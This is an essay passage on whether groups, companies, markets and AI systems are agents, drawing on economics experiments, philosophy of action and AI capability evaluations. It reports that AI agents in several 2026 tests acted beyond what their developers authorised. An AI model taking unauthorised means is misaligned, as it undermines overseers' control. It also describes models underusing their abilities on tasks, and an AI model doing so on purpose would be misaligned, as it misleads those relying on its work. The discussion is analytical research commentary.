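List's remark that a firm may be closer to economic man than any human being has some experimental support, at least for small groups. Gary Charness and Matthias Sutter reviewed the evidence in *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* (2012) and concluded that groups make fewer reasoning errors than individuals and are less swayed by social considerations. In one test of reasoning, people read a short description of Linda, a former philosophy student committed to social causes. Many judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In experiments by Charness and two colleagues, about 58% of people answering alone made this mistake, compared with 48% of pairs and 26% of groups of three.

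Tamar Kugler, Edgar Kausel and Martin Kocher reached a similar conclusion in a 2012 review of games where each side's result depends on what the other does. In one such game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Groups started out no better than individuals but learned faster and won more. There are exceptions, such as a set of auctions in which teams of three stayed in the bidding longer than individuals, paid higher prices and made less money.

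"More rational" here means closer to the predictions of game theory, which usually assume that players care only about their own payoff. In the trust game, one player can send money to another, the experimenter triples it, and the second player decides how much to return. A selfish receiver returns nothing, so a sender who expects this sends nothing. Groups send less than individuals do. This makes them more consistent in the sense that ranks List's firm above the baker who gives away a loaf, but two groups playing each other earn less in total from the experimenter than two trusting people would.

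Some psychologists think groups have something like general intelligence. Anita Woolley and her colleagues gave 699 people, working in groups of two to five, a range of tasks including puzzles and negotiations, and reported in 2010 that groups good at one task tended to be good at the others. A single factor explained over 40% of the variation. It had little to do with members' average intelligence, and more to do with how well they read other people's emotions and how evenly they shared the conversation. In 2017 Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the data and found weak support for a single factor, while Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found in new experiments that members' own IQs explained most of the differences between groups. Woolley's team replied in 2021 with results from 1,356 groups, in which the factor appeared again. Even if the factor is real, it only compares groups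 with each other, so the group that ranks highest could still do worse than its cleverest member working alone.

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article from a website about AI alignment and mathematics, proposes that whether an organisation is a greater agent than a person depends on how well the work divides. A passenger aircraft has thousands of parts that different people can design at the same time, so Boeing can produce a far better one than any single Boeing engineer could. Choosing a Go move can't be divided in this way, so a company the size of Microsoft entering a Go match in 2010 could have done little better than let its strongest player play, and would have lost to the world champion.

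Arbital's other example is the chess game that Garry Kasparov played in 1999 against "the World", tens of thousands of people who voted on each move over the internet. Kasparov won, but he could read much of the World's discussion online while his own analysis was private, so his win is weaker evidence than it looks. The World also gave him a very hard game, which few of its voters could have done alone. Still, voting on each move separately seems a poor way to carry out a plan, for much the same reason that voting on each proposition separately is a poor way to hold a consistent view.

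Arbital suggests that corporate strategy is more like Go than aircraft design, in that it is hard to divide among many people, and that companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee. Companies don't think faster than the people in them, and adding staff doesn't help when one person has to understand the whole problem. Staff also have their own interests, so an executive may turn down a profitable scheme that could send her to prison. The article gives these as reasons not to treat companies as a preview of superintelligent AI, which might run faster than people, improve its own methods of thinking and work with perfectly cooperative copies of itself. The claim about strategy is plausible, but Arbital supports it with games and general observation instead of a study of firms. Choosing a strategy also involves gathering facts about hundreds of markets, which is work that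 many people can share.

Companies have a clearer advantage in efficacy. Kuipers observes that the largest ones negotiate with governments as equals, and that a company has no natural lifespan, so its wealth can keep compounding after its founders die. The baker has neither advantage over the supermarket, but she has more independence. In *Dodge v. Ford*, a Michigan case from 1919, the court held that directors may choose the means of making a profit but may not replace profit with another end. Kuipers thinks the law gives directors more freedom than this, because they may consider workers or the climate if they can justify it by shareholders' long-term interests. The baker doesn't have to justify her choice to anyone. She can sell cheap bread for the rest of her life just because she likes feeding people. So the supermarket company doesn't dominate her, because it has greater agency in some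 respects and less in others.

### What a company can notice

Fischer and Ravizza's test depends on what an agent would do if its reasons were different, so we can apply it to the supermarket company without deciding whether the company has a mind. If the mills cut their charges, would the committee consider a lower price? If poorer customers stopped buying bread, would it see that as a reason against the increase, or only as a fall in sales?

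Someone in a company can recognise a reason that the company itself doesn't. A shop manager may see families putting loaves back on the shelf and think the price is unfair to them. If her weekly report has a box for units sold but none for this, the company hasn't recognised the reason. Conversely, an automatic rule that lowers prices near closing time responds to the cost of waste even on days when nobody in the company thinks about it.

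The ferry company shows how much can depend on these channels. The *Herald* sailed with its bow doors open. According to the public inquiry, captains in the fleet had already asked for lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, and managers on shore had turned them down. The reason for fitting the lights had therefore reached people with the power to act on it. Soon after the disaster the company fitted lights on similar ships, so it could react to that reason once the consequences of ignoring it were serious enough. By Fischer and Ravizza's standard, this is some evidence that the company was moderately responsive to reasons and could be responsible for what happened. The company resembles the weak-willed fan more than the buyer who can't see that $6 million is too much for a ticket.

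Their theory also requires agents to see themselves as fair targets for other people's reactions. Kuipers doubts that a company can take responsibility in anything like the human sense, since it can't feel shame or guilt. But the requirement is about how an agent sees itself, not what it feels. A company may come close to meeting it by investigating complaints, admitting fault and changing its procedures as a result, but not if it treats fines as a business expense, even if all its directors feel guilty.

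### Minutes, press releases and the question "Why?"

Kuipers notes that companies keep part of their knowledge in documents and most of it in the heads and skills of their members. The reason for the price rise could be in either. Minutes that nobody reads are at best a true report of that reason. They are most like a person's practical knowledge when the company uses them, for example to put the price back on the agenda once flour deliveries resume.

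If the committee voted only on the new price, its members may have had no reason in common, like the judges who voted only on liability. The secretary still has to record a reason, and "owing to the flour shortage" then makes the decision look more unified than it was, even if the secretary sincerely believes it. If the committee votes on its reasons first, the secretary can record them accurately, provided no member votes to get the result she wants, as Judge 1 did.

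Press statements are further from the decision. The press officer resembles the speaking half of the split-brain patient's brain, which explained a choice made by the half that couldn't talk. If the committee wanted a bigger margin but told her the reason was the shortage, she passes on a false reason without lying, though whoever briefed her may have lied. If nobody told her anything and she worked out a likely reason from the news, the company has confabulated in almost the way a person does.

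Nisbett and Wilson compare people's explanations of their own behaviour with those of an outside observer. On that test, the company can probably explain its price better than a newspaper can, because its staff have read the emails. But a court can order the company to hand those emails over, and an auditor who reads them all may understand the decision better than anyone who took part in it. So a company has secrets, but it's hard to see what it could know about itself that an outsider with the files and the chance to question its staff could not learn.

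The philosopher Ben Laurence has adapted Anscombe's question "Why?" to groups. According to an essay in Forma de Vida, he holds that people act together intentionally if and only if what each of them is doing can be explained as a means to the same action. For example, one member of a gang drives the car and another empties the safe, and both are robbing the bank. A person acts as part of a group if and only if a special collective sense of "Why?" applies to what he does. Laurence doesn't suppose that the group has one mind.

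We might ask a shelf-stacker in the supermarket why she is changing a label, and she might say, "We're putting up the price of bread." She may not know why the price is going up, but her manager knows that the committee ordered it, and the committee knows that it wanted to protect the margin. The man at Anscombe's pump could give the whole series of answers himself, but here several people each know part of it, and the company can explain itself only if the parts fit together. Often they don't: if the manager has told his staff that the mills are to blame, a customer will get one answer in the shop and another at head office.

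Forma de Vida's essay objects that many collective actions aren't like bank robberies. Few participants in the Russian Revolution meant to bring about what we now call by that name, and the description that unites their actions mostly came later. If the collective "Why?" didn't apply to them at the time, Laurence seems to have to say either that the Revolution was a coincidence or that it wasn't a collective action, and the essay treats both as hard to accept. Companies face this difficulty less often, because someone usually writes the plan down first. But a chain can become the most expensive place in town to buy food through hundreds of separate decisions that nobody added up, and then "we" have done something that no one in the company can explain as an aim.

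The essay cites Adam Smith's remark that two greyhounds chasing the same hare can seem to be working together when they merely want the same thing at the same moment. Buyers on the grain exchange can also seem to be working together. But if one of them were asked why they are all driving up the price of wheat, he could give only his own reasons for buying.

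## Whether markets are agents

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek imagines that tin becomes scarce, either because someone has found a new use for it or because a source of supply has disappeared. People who use tin see only that it costs more, so they use less of it. Some switch to substitutes, which then become more expensive too, and the adjustment spreads through the economy although hardly anyone knows what started it. Hayek thinks it very significant that users don't need to know which of the two causes made tin scarce.

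A rise in the price of wheat can lead bakers on several continents to use less flour in the same week, which no company could order them to do. If we measured agency by effects alone, markets would be among the greatest agents.

### Knowledge that nobody has as a whole

Hayek was trying to explain how a society can use knowledge that no single person has. Much of it concerns a particular time and place, such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are about to sail half empty. A central planner would struggle to use this knowledge because statistics leave out such details. Prices let each person act on what she knows locally while adjusting to what everyone else knows. Hayek compares producers who watch prices to an engineer who watches a few dials.

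Hayek compared prices to the values that help one person coordinate the parts of a plan. He said that a single mind with all the information might conceivably have reached the same solution as the market, but concluded that no such mind was needed. Nobody designed the price system, he wrote, and the people it guides "usually do not know why they are made to do what they do".

In *The Mirage of Social Justice* (1976), Hayek drew a moral conclusion from this. An article from the Austrian Institute quotes his claim that "only human conduct can be called just or unjust", and adds that the market is "not an actor at all". If nobody decided that wheat should cost a fifth more, a family that can no longer afford bread has suffered a misfortune but not an injustice. He didn't extend this to companies. *The Mantle of Justice* explains that he thought a firm can act towards an end, whereas a spontaneous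 order, which has no central direction, has no coherent set of goals.

*Is Social Justice a Mirage?* (2023) points out that critics of social justice must also deal with rules that predictably favour some groups over others. Hayek could accept much of this, because he thought market rules could be just or unjust, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Markets* (2013) notes. If legislators keep a rule that lets large grain buyers see everyone else's orders first, we can hold the legislators responsible for the outcome without treating the market as an agent.

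Hayek's argument doesn't rule out that the market intended the price rise, though. No trader intended it, but a group can reach a decision that all its members reject, as the employee-owned company did when it gave up the pay rise. So we need to look for signs of a goal in the market itself.

### When a government caps the price

The best evidence that a market has a goal comes from attempts to stop it from working. Suppose a government caps the price of bread well below what people would pay. Shops sell out early and queues form. Some bakers make smaller loaves, and others keep bread back for customers who secretly pay extra. If the government bans the sale of bread, people buy it through intermediaries, and if the currency collapses, they pay in foreign notes or in goods. Who gets the bread still depends on what people will give up for it. Hayek noted that even when quoted prices are rigid,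 the same forces still largely operate through the other terms of the contract.

This looks like a dog finding the front gate shut and going round to the back. But a dammed river also takes another route downhill, and Herzog (2020), in *The epistemic division of labour in markets*, says that Hayek's account suggests a system of communicating vessels, in which a change of pressure in one place spreads to all the others. We credit the dog with a goal because its detour is hard to explain without one, whereas we can explain the queue by the fact that each person in it wants bread.

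A queue would also be an odd choice for a market that was trying to put bread to its best use. An extra pound slipped to the baker is still there for him to spend, but an hour spent queuing is lost to the customer and gained by nobody. Whether people end up queuing or bribing probably depends on things like how strictly the police enforce the cap, rather than on which is better for buyers and sellers as a whole.

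Some market responses to price controls don't require traders to have a strategy. In theory, a cap set above the going price should make no difference, but in experiments with people it does. Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, reports that Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder reproduced five of seven known effects of such controls using computer traders that chose their prices at random.

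### Traders with one line of code

Gode and Sunder first used random traders in an experiment published in 1993. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, explains that it grew out of a course at Carnegie Mellon University in which students wrote trading programs. The students wanted to compete against a program by Sunder, so he and Gode wrote one with a single line of code. A buyer bid a random amount between zero and what the item was worth to it, and a seller asked for a random amount between its cost and $200. The traders had no memory and didn't learn or try to maximise anything.

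Six buyers and six sellers traded in a double auction, where buyers can raise the best bid, sellers can undercut the best offer, and a trade takes place when the two meet. Allocative efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that traders achieve. The random traders reached about 99%, as the students had. Gode and Sunder suspected a bug and spent months searching for it. They found many bugs, but none that changed the result.

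Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, gives an example that shows how much could have gone wrong. Buyers value five units at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and sellers can supply five units at costs of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The best result is for the three highest-value purchases to go with the three lowest-cost sales:

(10 − 1) + (8 − 3) + (6 − 5) = 15

If the unit worth 10 is matched with the one that costs 9, the unit worth 8 with the one that costs 7, and so on, nobody makes a loss, but the five trades gain only 1 each, for a total of 5 and an efficiency of 33%. The double auction makes this unlikely because only the highest bid and the lowest offer can trade at any moment. A buyer who picks a random number up to 10 will usually outbid one who picks a random number up to 4, so the buyers who value the item most tend to trade first.

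Gode and Sunder also tried traders that could bid more than an item was worth to them or sell it below cost. According to *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009), the average efficiency of these traders in five markets ranged from 48.8% to 90%. Gode and Sunder treated the ban on losing trades as a budget constraint, and so as one of the market's rules. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, reply that no market could enforce it. An exchange can stop the baker from bidding money she doesn't have, but it can't stop her from paying more for flour than it's worth to her, because it has no access to that value. She has to rely on her own judgement to refuse a bad deal. Tubaro agrees that the traders bound by the ban have more than zero intelligence.

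Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that prices settled down. In their simulations, prices within a trading period had a median standard deviation of 8.53 for random traders, compared with 1.70 for people and 1.74 for traders that learned from earlier bids. They compare the random traders' market to a grain exchange where the first wheat contract of the day sells for $624, the next for $371 and the one after that for $736, day after day. Efficiency isn't guaranteed either. *Time Matters* (2021) reports that random traders match people only when supply and demand respond to price to a similar degree, and in Sunder's own mathematical model, efficiency can fall to about 80% when many of the bidders ought not to trade at all.

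A market can reach an efficient result without anyone aiming at it, though its traders must avoid losses and, for prices to be steady, do some learning. This doesn't settle whether the market is an agent, because neurons don't aim at anything either, and functionalists expect agents to have mindless parts. Sunder compares markets to bright feathers, many of which get their colour from the arrangement of tiny fibres rather than from pigment, and turn dull when crushed. A market's efficiency could likewise come from how it is arranged. But colour isn't a goal, so we still have to find out whether a market's arrangement gives it a goal.

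### What a market could want

Efficiency is the obvious candidate for a market's goal, and the double auction might score well for it on a formal measure of goal-directedness. Yet efficiency drops when traders can take part in several linked markets at once, according to work by Antoni Bosch-Domènech and Sunder that Ladley reviews, and nothing in those markets corrects the loss. Accurate prices are another candidate. In a common experiment, people trade an asset that pays a dividend each period and that the experimenter buys back at a fixed price at the end. The asset is worth less after every payment, but people often bid its price well above its value before the price crashes. An agent can pursue a goal badly, so these failures don't rule out either goal. But it is hard to say what makes efficiency or accuracy the market's goal rather than a result it often produces.

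We might do better to look at what the buyers in a market choose as a whole, and ask whether those choices could be one person's. Suppose two households have £10 each. One always buys four packets of tea and spends the rest on bread, while the other always buys four loaves and spends the rest on tea. Between Monday and Tuesday, the two prices swap:

| | Monday: loaf £1, tea £2 | Tuesday: loaf £2, tea £1 |
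|---|---|---|
| Tea household | 2 loaves, 4 packets | 3 loaves, 4 packets |
| Bread household | 4 loaves, 3 packets | 4 loaves, 2 packets |
| Total | 6 loaves, 7 packets | 7 loaves, 6 packets |

Each household's choices are consistent, but those of a single shopper who bought the combined totals would not be. On Monday she spends £20 on six loaves and seven packets, though she could have had seven loaves and six packets for £19. On Tuesday the price of bread has doubled, yet she buys more of it, spending £20 on seven loaves and six packets when Monday's basket would now cost £19. Each day she passes up the cheaper basket, even though she buys that same basket on the other day, when it costs more.

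Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved in the early 1970s that this problem is very general. They studied excess demand, which is the total people want to buy minus the total they have to sell. If everyone is rational, excess demand can't jump suddenly as prices change, it depends only on relative prices, and the value of what people want to buy must equal the value of what they offer. Otherwise it can follow almost any pattern, provided there are at least as many people as goods. A market of rational people can therefore have a total demand unlike any rational person's. Tubaro notes that this theorem and the random-trader experiment together suggest that individual rationality is neither necessary nor sufficient for order in a market.

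The theorem shows what can happen, but not how often. If every household had the same tastes and divided its money in the same proportions whatever its income, total demand would look like one person's. Real people are also sometimes inconsistent, and they are still agents. So the theorem doesn't prove that a market has no preferences, but it does mean that we can't assume a market has them just because its members do.

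John Wentworth, who writes about the theory of agents, offers a way to defend the market against the charge of confusion. Someone who prefers rye bread to white, white to brown and brown to rye can be exploited, because she would pay a penny for each swap and end up three pence poorer with the loaf she started with. According to a standard argument, any agent who can't be exploited this way has a single consistent ranking of outcomes. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth presents markets as a counterexample. A dealer who mistook the two households for one confused shopper might hope to charge them for swapping the baskets back and forth, but he would have to trade with each household separately, and neither would accept a swap that left it worse off.

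Yet the market has no single ranking. Suppose the baker and her rival both want the last sack of flour more than anything the other can offer for it. Whoever starts with the flour keeps it. The market isn't indifferent between the baker having the flour and the rival having it. If it were, adding a free bag of sugar to one of these outcomes would be enough to decide who ends up with the flour, but whoever has the flour still refuses to part with it.

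Wentworth and David Lorell later argued, in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), that the parts of such a system could often gain by agreeing in advance how to handle stand-offs like this one, which would push the whole towards a single ranking. Wentworth's example still shows that a system without such agreements can behave sensibly while lacking a single ranking. But the example gives much less support to the idea that a market is an agent, because ten strangers in a waiting room who each refuse bad bargains are just as hard to exploit but share no goal.

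### The shares of Morton Thiokol

Markets can seem to know things that none of their members could explain. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. Michael Maloney and Harold Mulherin studied that day's trading in the shares of the shuttle's four main contractors. By the end of the day, Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, had lost about 12% of its value, while the other three had lost around 3%. No one had yet publicly explained the accident. Months later, a presidential commission found that a seal in one of Thiokol's boosters had failed.

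This is one event, and a random guess would have picked the right company one time in four. A company that depended more heavily on the shuttle would also have lost more, whoever was to blame. The difference is still striking, and somebody may have had good information. Engineers at Thiokol, worried about the seals, had argued the evening before that it was too cold to launch safely. But Maloney and Mulherin couldn't establish how the information got into the price. It could have come from many people who each had a small part of it. One trader may have known who made the boosters, another may have thought the explosion looked like a fuel problem, and a third may have noticed that others were selling.

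The price could therefore have carried information about the shuttle that no participant was able to state. But to know why it acted, the market would have to know why Thiokol's shares fell, and the price doesn't contain the reason. A lost contract or an expected lawsuit would have caused the same fall. Hayek's tin price also leaves out the cause of the shortage, and he considered this a strength, since people can respond quickly to a single number.

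A journalist might write that the shares fell on fears about the boosters, but she would be guessing as an outside observer. The market gives no explanation of its own to compare with hers, so it can't even confabulate.

### What a market responds to

The market does better on Fischer and Ravizza's test of responsiveness to reasons, which doesn't require self-knowledge. If the flour shortage turned out to be a rumour, the price of wheat would fall, probably before the supermarket's committee could meet. But moral responsibility also requires recognising some moral reasons.

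Herzog describes shoppers in Britain who bought clothes from the chain Primark in 2014 and found stitched-in messages about exhausting hours and degrading conditions. The year before, a factory building in Bangladesh had collapsed and killed more than 1,100 garment workers. Prices carried information about supply and demand from the factories to the shops, but not about working conditions in the factories. Herzog argues that people in such markets often don't know what they are doing. In Anscombe's terms, the shopper knows that she is buying a shirt but not that she is helping to pay for a sweatshop. If that's right, a market can reduce the agency of the people in it while letting them benefit from knowledge they don't have.

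Herzog adds that real markets also pass on information through brands, product reviews and conversations between suppliers. If enough shoppers hear about the factory and stop buying, the price of the shirts will fall. But then the shoppers are the ones recognising a moral reason, and the price reflects only their refusal to buy. Similarly, a family's hunger doesn't affect the price of wheat unless the family, or someone who cares about it, has money to spend. A market also doesn't see itself as a fair target for blame, so it can't take responsibility in Fischer and Ravizza's sense.

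Most of the other accounts of agency also exclude the grain market. Davidson's requires a desire and a belief that cause the price to rise, and only the traders seem to have these. Korsgaard and Velleman require a point of view from which to endorse or understand one's motives. Those who follow Searle would require the market to have a mind. The market may maintain itself to some extent, as enactivists require, since good prices attract the traders who keep it going, but it's hard to say where one market stops and the next begins.

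Dennett's test is the easiest to pass, but the grain market doesn't clearly pass it. "People will find a way round the cap" is a good prediction, but making it requires attributing goals only to people. Supply and demand usually predict the price of wheat better than a theory about what the market wants. A market could pass the test if its behaviour were easier to predict from a goal of its own.

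One objection to the whole case for market agency is that a market is simply an environment in which agents act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines markets this way, as institutions in which individuals or collective agents exchange goods and services. A definition can't settle the matter, because a company is also a place where people pursue their own aims. Unlike a market, though, a company adopts the result as its own. When the supermarket's committee votes for a higher bread price, the company adopts that price, plans around it and can later be held to it. When bids on the grain exchange raise the wheat price, each trader uses the new price, but nobody adopts it on behalf of the market.

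A market could become part of how an agent makes decisions. For example, if a supermarket let its staff bet on next month's sales and used the odds to set the price of bread, the betting would be part of how the company decides what to charge. Customers who disliked the price could complain to the company.

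## How AI systems compare with people in agency

People usually give an AI agent its goal, whereas a grain market's goal is hard to identify. The hotel chain gave its purchasing system a target, so we can compare how well the system pursues it with how well a person would. Under the dominance rule, the system can have more agency than the baker only if it at least matches her on every dimension.

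### How long a task they can finish

Efficacy depends partly on permission, since even a program that forecasts harvests perfectly can't buy flour without access to an account. Researchers therefore tend to measure the difficulty of the tasks a system can complete when it has the tools it needs. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) proposed the best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A system's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing.

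METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* how it calculates an AI agent's time horizon. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a large set of tasks, and records how long they take. It then runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to estimate the agent's probability of success at each task length. A two-hour horizon means the agent has an estimated 50% chance of success on tasks that take the professionals two hours.

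A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and sometimes completed the rest.

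In February 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes, meaning that it would succeed about half the time on tasks that take people that long. In March, METR corrected an error that had affected its measurements, which lowered the estimate to about 12 hours. The February estimate of the 80% horizon, the length of task the model would complete about four times in five, was only 1 hour 3 minutes.

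METR added an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, in May, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a model can do nearly everything in a test, the test can't show how much more it could do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models kept improving exponentially on some tasks, but they were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. Models designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

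The horizons are less certain than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could become 5 or 28 hours. METR also counts only successful human attempts. Including failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, because the tasks are then rated as harder for people.

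The estimates also depend on which tasks are used. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI systems as tasks that take people half an hour. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

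METR's two-hour tasks are ones that a new employee or freelancer, who doesn't already know the project, could do in two hours. They are also tidier than most jobs. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data released by OpenAI and Google, that horizons on real work inside those companies are far shorter, and that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. So the best systems can match a skilled newcomer on many well-specified software tasks, and are usually faster when they succeed. They still do worse than an experienced person on long, messy work that has to be right most of the time.

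### Whether they use the abilities they have

A system can fail at a task because it isn't able to do it or because it doesn't fully use the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as:

(actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

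In one task, a model had to choose two blocks that would make the tallest possible tower. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were inaccurate. To find out what the model was capable of, Everitt and colleagues separately asked it to estimate the height of a single block, then simulated a builder who made errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. If towers of two random blocks average 15 cm, the simulated builder's average 18 cm and the model's average 17 cm, the model's score is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67. A model that measures badly could still score 1 by making full use of its measurements.

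Most of the eight models scored below 1 on some tasks. Every model measured each block fewer times when it needed the heights for a larger task than when its only task was to estimate a height. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped but didn't close the gap. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model.

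Everitt and colleagues didn't test people, so their study can't show whether people use their abilities more fully than models do. Many people also take one measurement when they should take two. The researchers tested models in spring 2025, and newer ones may do better. A model may also score low because it has a competing goal. If its training rewarded short answers, taking only one measurement could help it keep its answer short.

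Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, navigate grids with walls, and trained a much smaller network, called a probe, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The probe identified about 70% of the cells correctly. It located the model's position and the goal only approximately, and often missed walls.

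On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one, so the model may have been heading for the goal using a bad map. But some of these matches must be luck, because there are only four possible moves and often more than one is right. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than they fitted the single most likely reconstruction, so the probe seems to miss some of what the model uses. Directly altering the model's internal activity changed its moves only under some conditions, so the researchers haven't established that the map guides the model.

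### Which goals they choose

Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, compared models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. Each player chose one of six potions, guessed its recipe and found out whether the guess was right. After 144 free choices came a surprise test on all six potions. Nobody had promised a reward for learning them, so players who did so were mostly following their own interest. The table gives averages for people and for 50 runs of each model:

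| | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the same potion as last time | 54% | 53% | 93% | 93% |
| Correct recipes while choosing freely | 40% | 70% | 87% | 7% |
| Correct recipes in the surprise test | 64% | 99% | 22% | 16% |

GPT-5 typically found one recipe that worked and kept brewing that potion. It did far better than people when it could choose which potion to brew, but far worse when it had to brew the others. Prompting it to reason step by step didn't make it explore more. Sticking to one recipe may be rational, since the instructions never asked anyone to learn every recipe. But people explored without being asked, and so did Gemini 2.5 Pro, which learned the recipes better than most people.

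Another game tested whether players would give up a goal when another became better. They filled fishing nets with crabs, octopuses or fish, one kind to a net. Each turn offered different amounts of each animal, and switching to another kind meant losing what was already in the net. Sometimes the offers changed so much that switching was clearly better.

People tend to switch too late in this game. Molinaro and colleagues measured how much better switching had to be before a player was as likely to switch as to stay. A perfect player would score zero. The average score was 3.2 for people, 2.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.6 for GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched too rarely for the researchers to calculate a score. It abandoned its first choice in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each of those. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, switched too readily.

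Some models are worse than people at choosing goals, and at least one does about as well. Gemini's result may be less impressive than it looks, because it may have trained on the human data for the fishing game, which were public. Newer models may behave differently, but GPT-5.4 also tended to repeat itself in the potion game, which it played through the same kind of web page that people used.

### Who sets the larger goals

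Choosing among given options is a small part of independence. People can also change their own goals, as when a baker decides to stop being a baker. Chai and Railton note that people still give AI agents most of their final goals and leave them to work out the steps. For example, a passenger tells a driverless car where to go, and the car chooses the route.

AI research is a useful test of how far this is changing, because laboratories have strong reasons to automate as much of it as they can. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, with people supervising. The figure is self-reported and based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that its own systems could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days,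 but that "people still set our research priorities".

METR also examined Anthropic's work from August to October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but people at the company said that research advanced mainly with AI's help, not through fully autonomous contributions. Readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement because Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

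These accounts are compatible, because a model can lead a piece of work within a programme that people chose. In several tests during 2026, AI agents acted beyond what their developers had authorised. An agent that does this to reach an assigned goal has used means nobody authorised, but it hasn't replaced the goal. On the available evidence, AI systems remain well below an ordinary adult in setting their own final goals, even where they do much of the work.

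### Whether they respond to reasons

Sekatskaya (2026) argues in *Against Coercion* that current language models already respond to reasons to some degree. Developers train them to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims often conflict. For example, someone whose friend has written a mediocre novel can't be both completely honest and completely supportive, and a model asked about the novel has the same difficulty. Sekatskaya thinks no fixed rule could settle all such cases, so the model must weigh what is at stake in each. She asks why a model that can respond to a user's reasons couldn't also respond to its own.

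Responding to someone else's reasons doesn't by itself give a system reasons of its own. The purchasing system can track why the hotels need cheap flour, but it doesn't need flour. Sekatskaya also relies on the weak standard of responsiveness, which even the erratic buyer of concert tickets meets, and which Fischer and Ravizza rejected as too low for moral responsibility.

Critics can also object that models only conform to reasons, without responding to them. A navigation device that warns drivers to slow down near a school conforms to a reason, the children's safety, but doesn't respond to it. If the school closes and nobody updates the map, the warnings continue. A model that learned from millions of texts in which people weighed reasons might likewise produce the right answer without responding to the reasons that make it right.

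One way to test whether a system's behaviour depends on its reasons is to change the reasons and see whether the behaviour changes, then change something irrelevant and see whether the behaviour stays the same. The model that Arghal and colleagues tested did well on part of this. Turning a grid on its side or reflecting it changed which moves were right, and the model's moves changed accordingly, with no significant loss of accuracy. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key every time.

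The model did less well when the researchers removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. It still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves took it towards the key. When the key lay on one of two equally good routes, the model picked it up 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

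Wording also affected performance in the potion game. When Molinaro and colleagues replaced potions and ingredients with acrobatic moves and their parts, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate while choosing freely rose from 7% to 45%, though the game's structure was the same. In the original version, the potion it chose most often was the first on the list in every run. People showed no such preference on average, though many used the on-screen order of the ingredients to test recipes systematically.

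It isn't always obvious which words in a prompt are irrelevant. Everitt and colleagues also told a model "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother", and it built worse towers. If an answer doesn't matter, there is less reason to try hard, so the model may have been responding appropriately.

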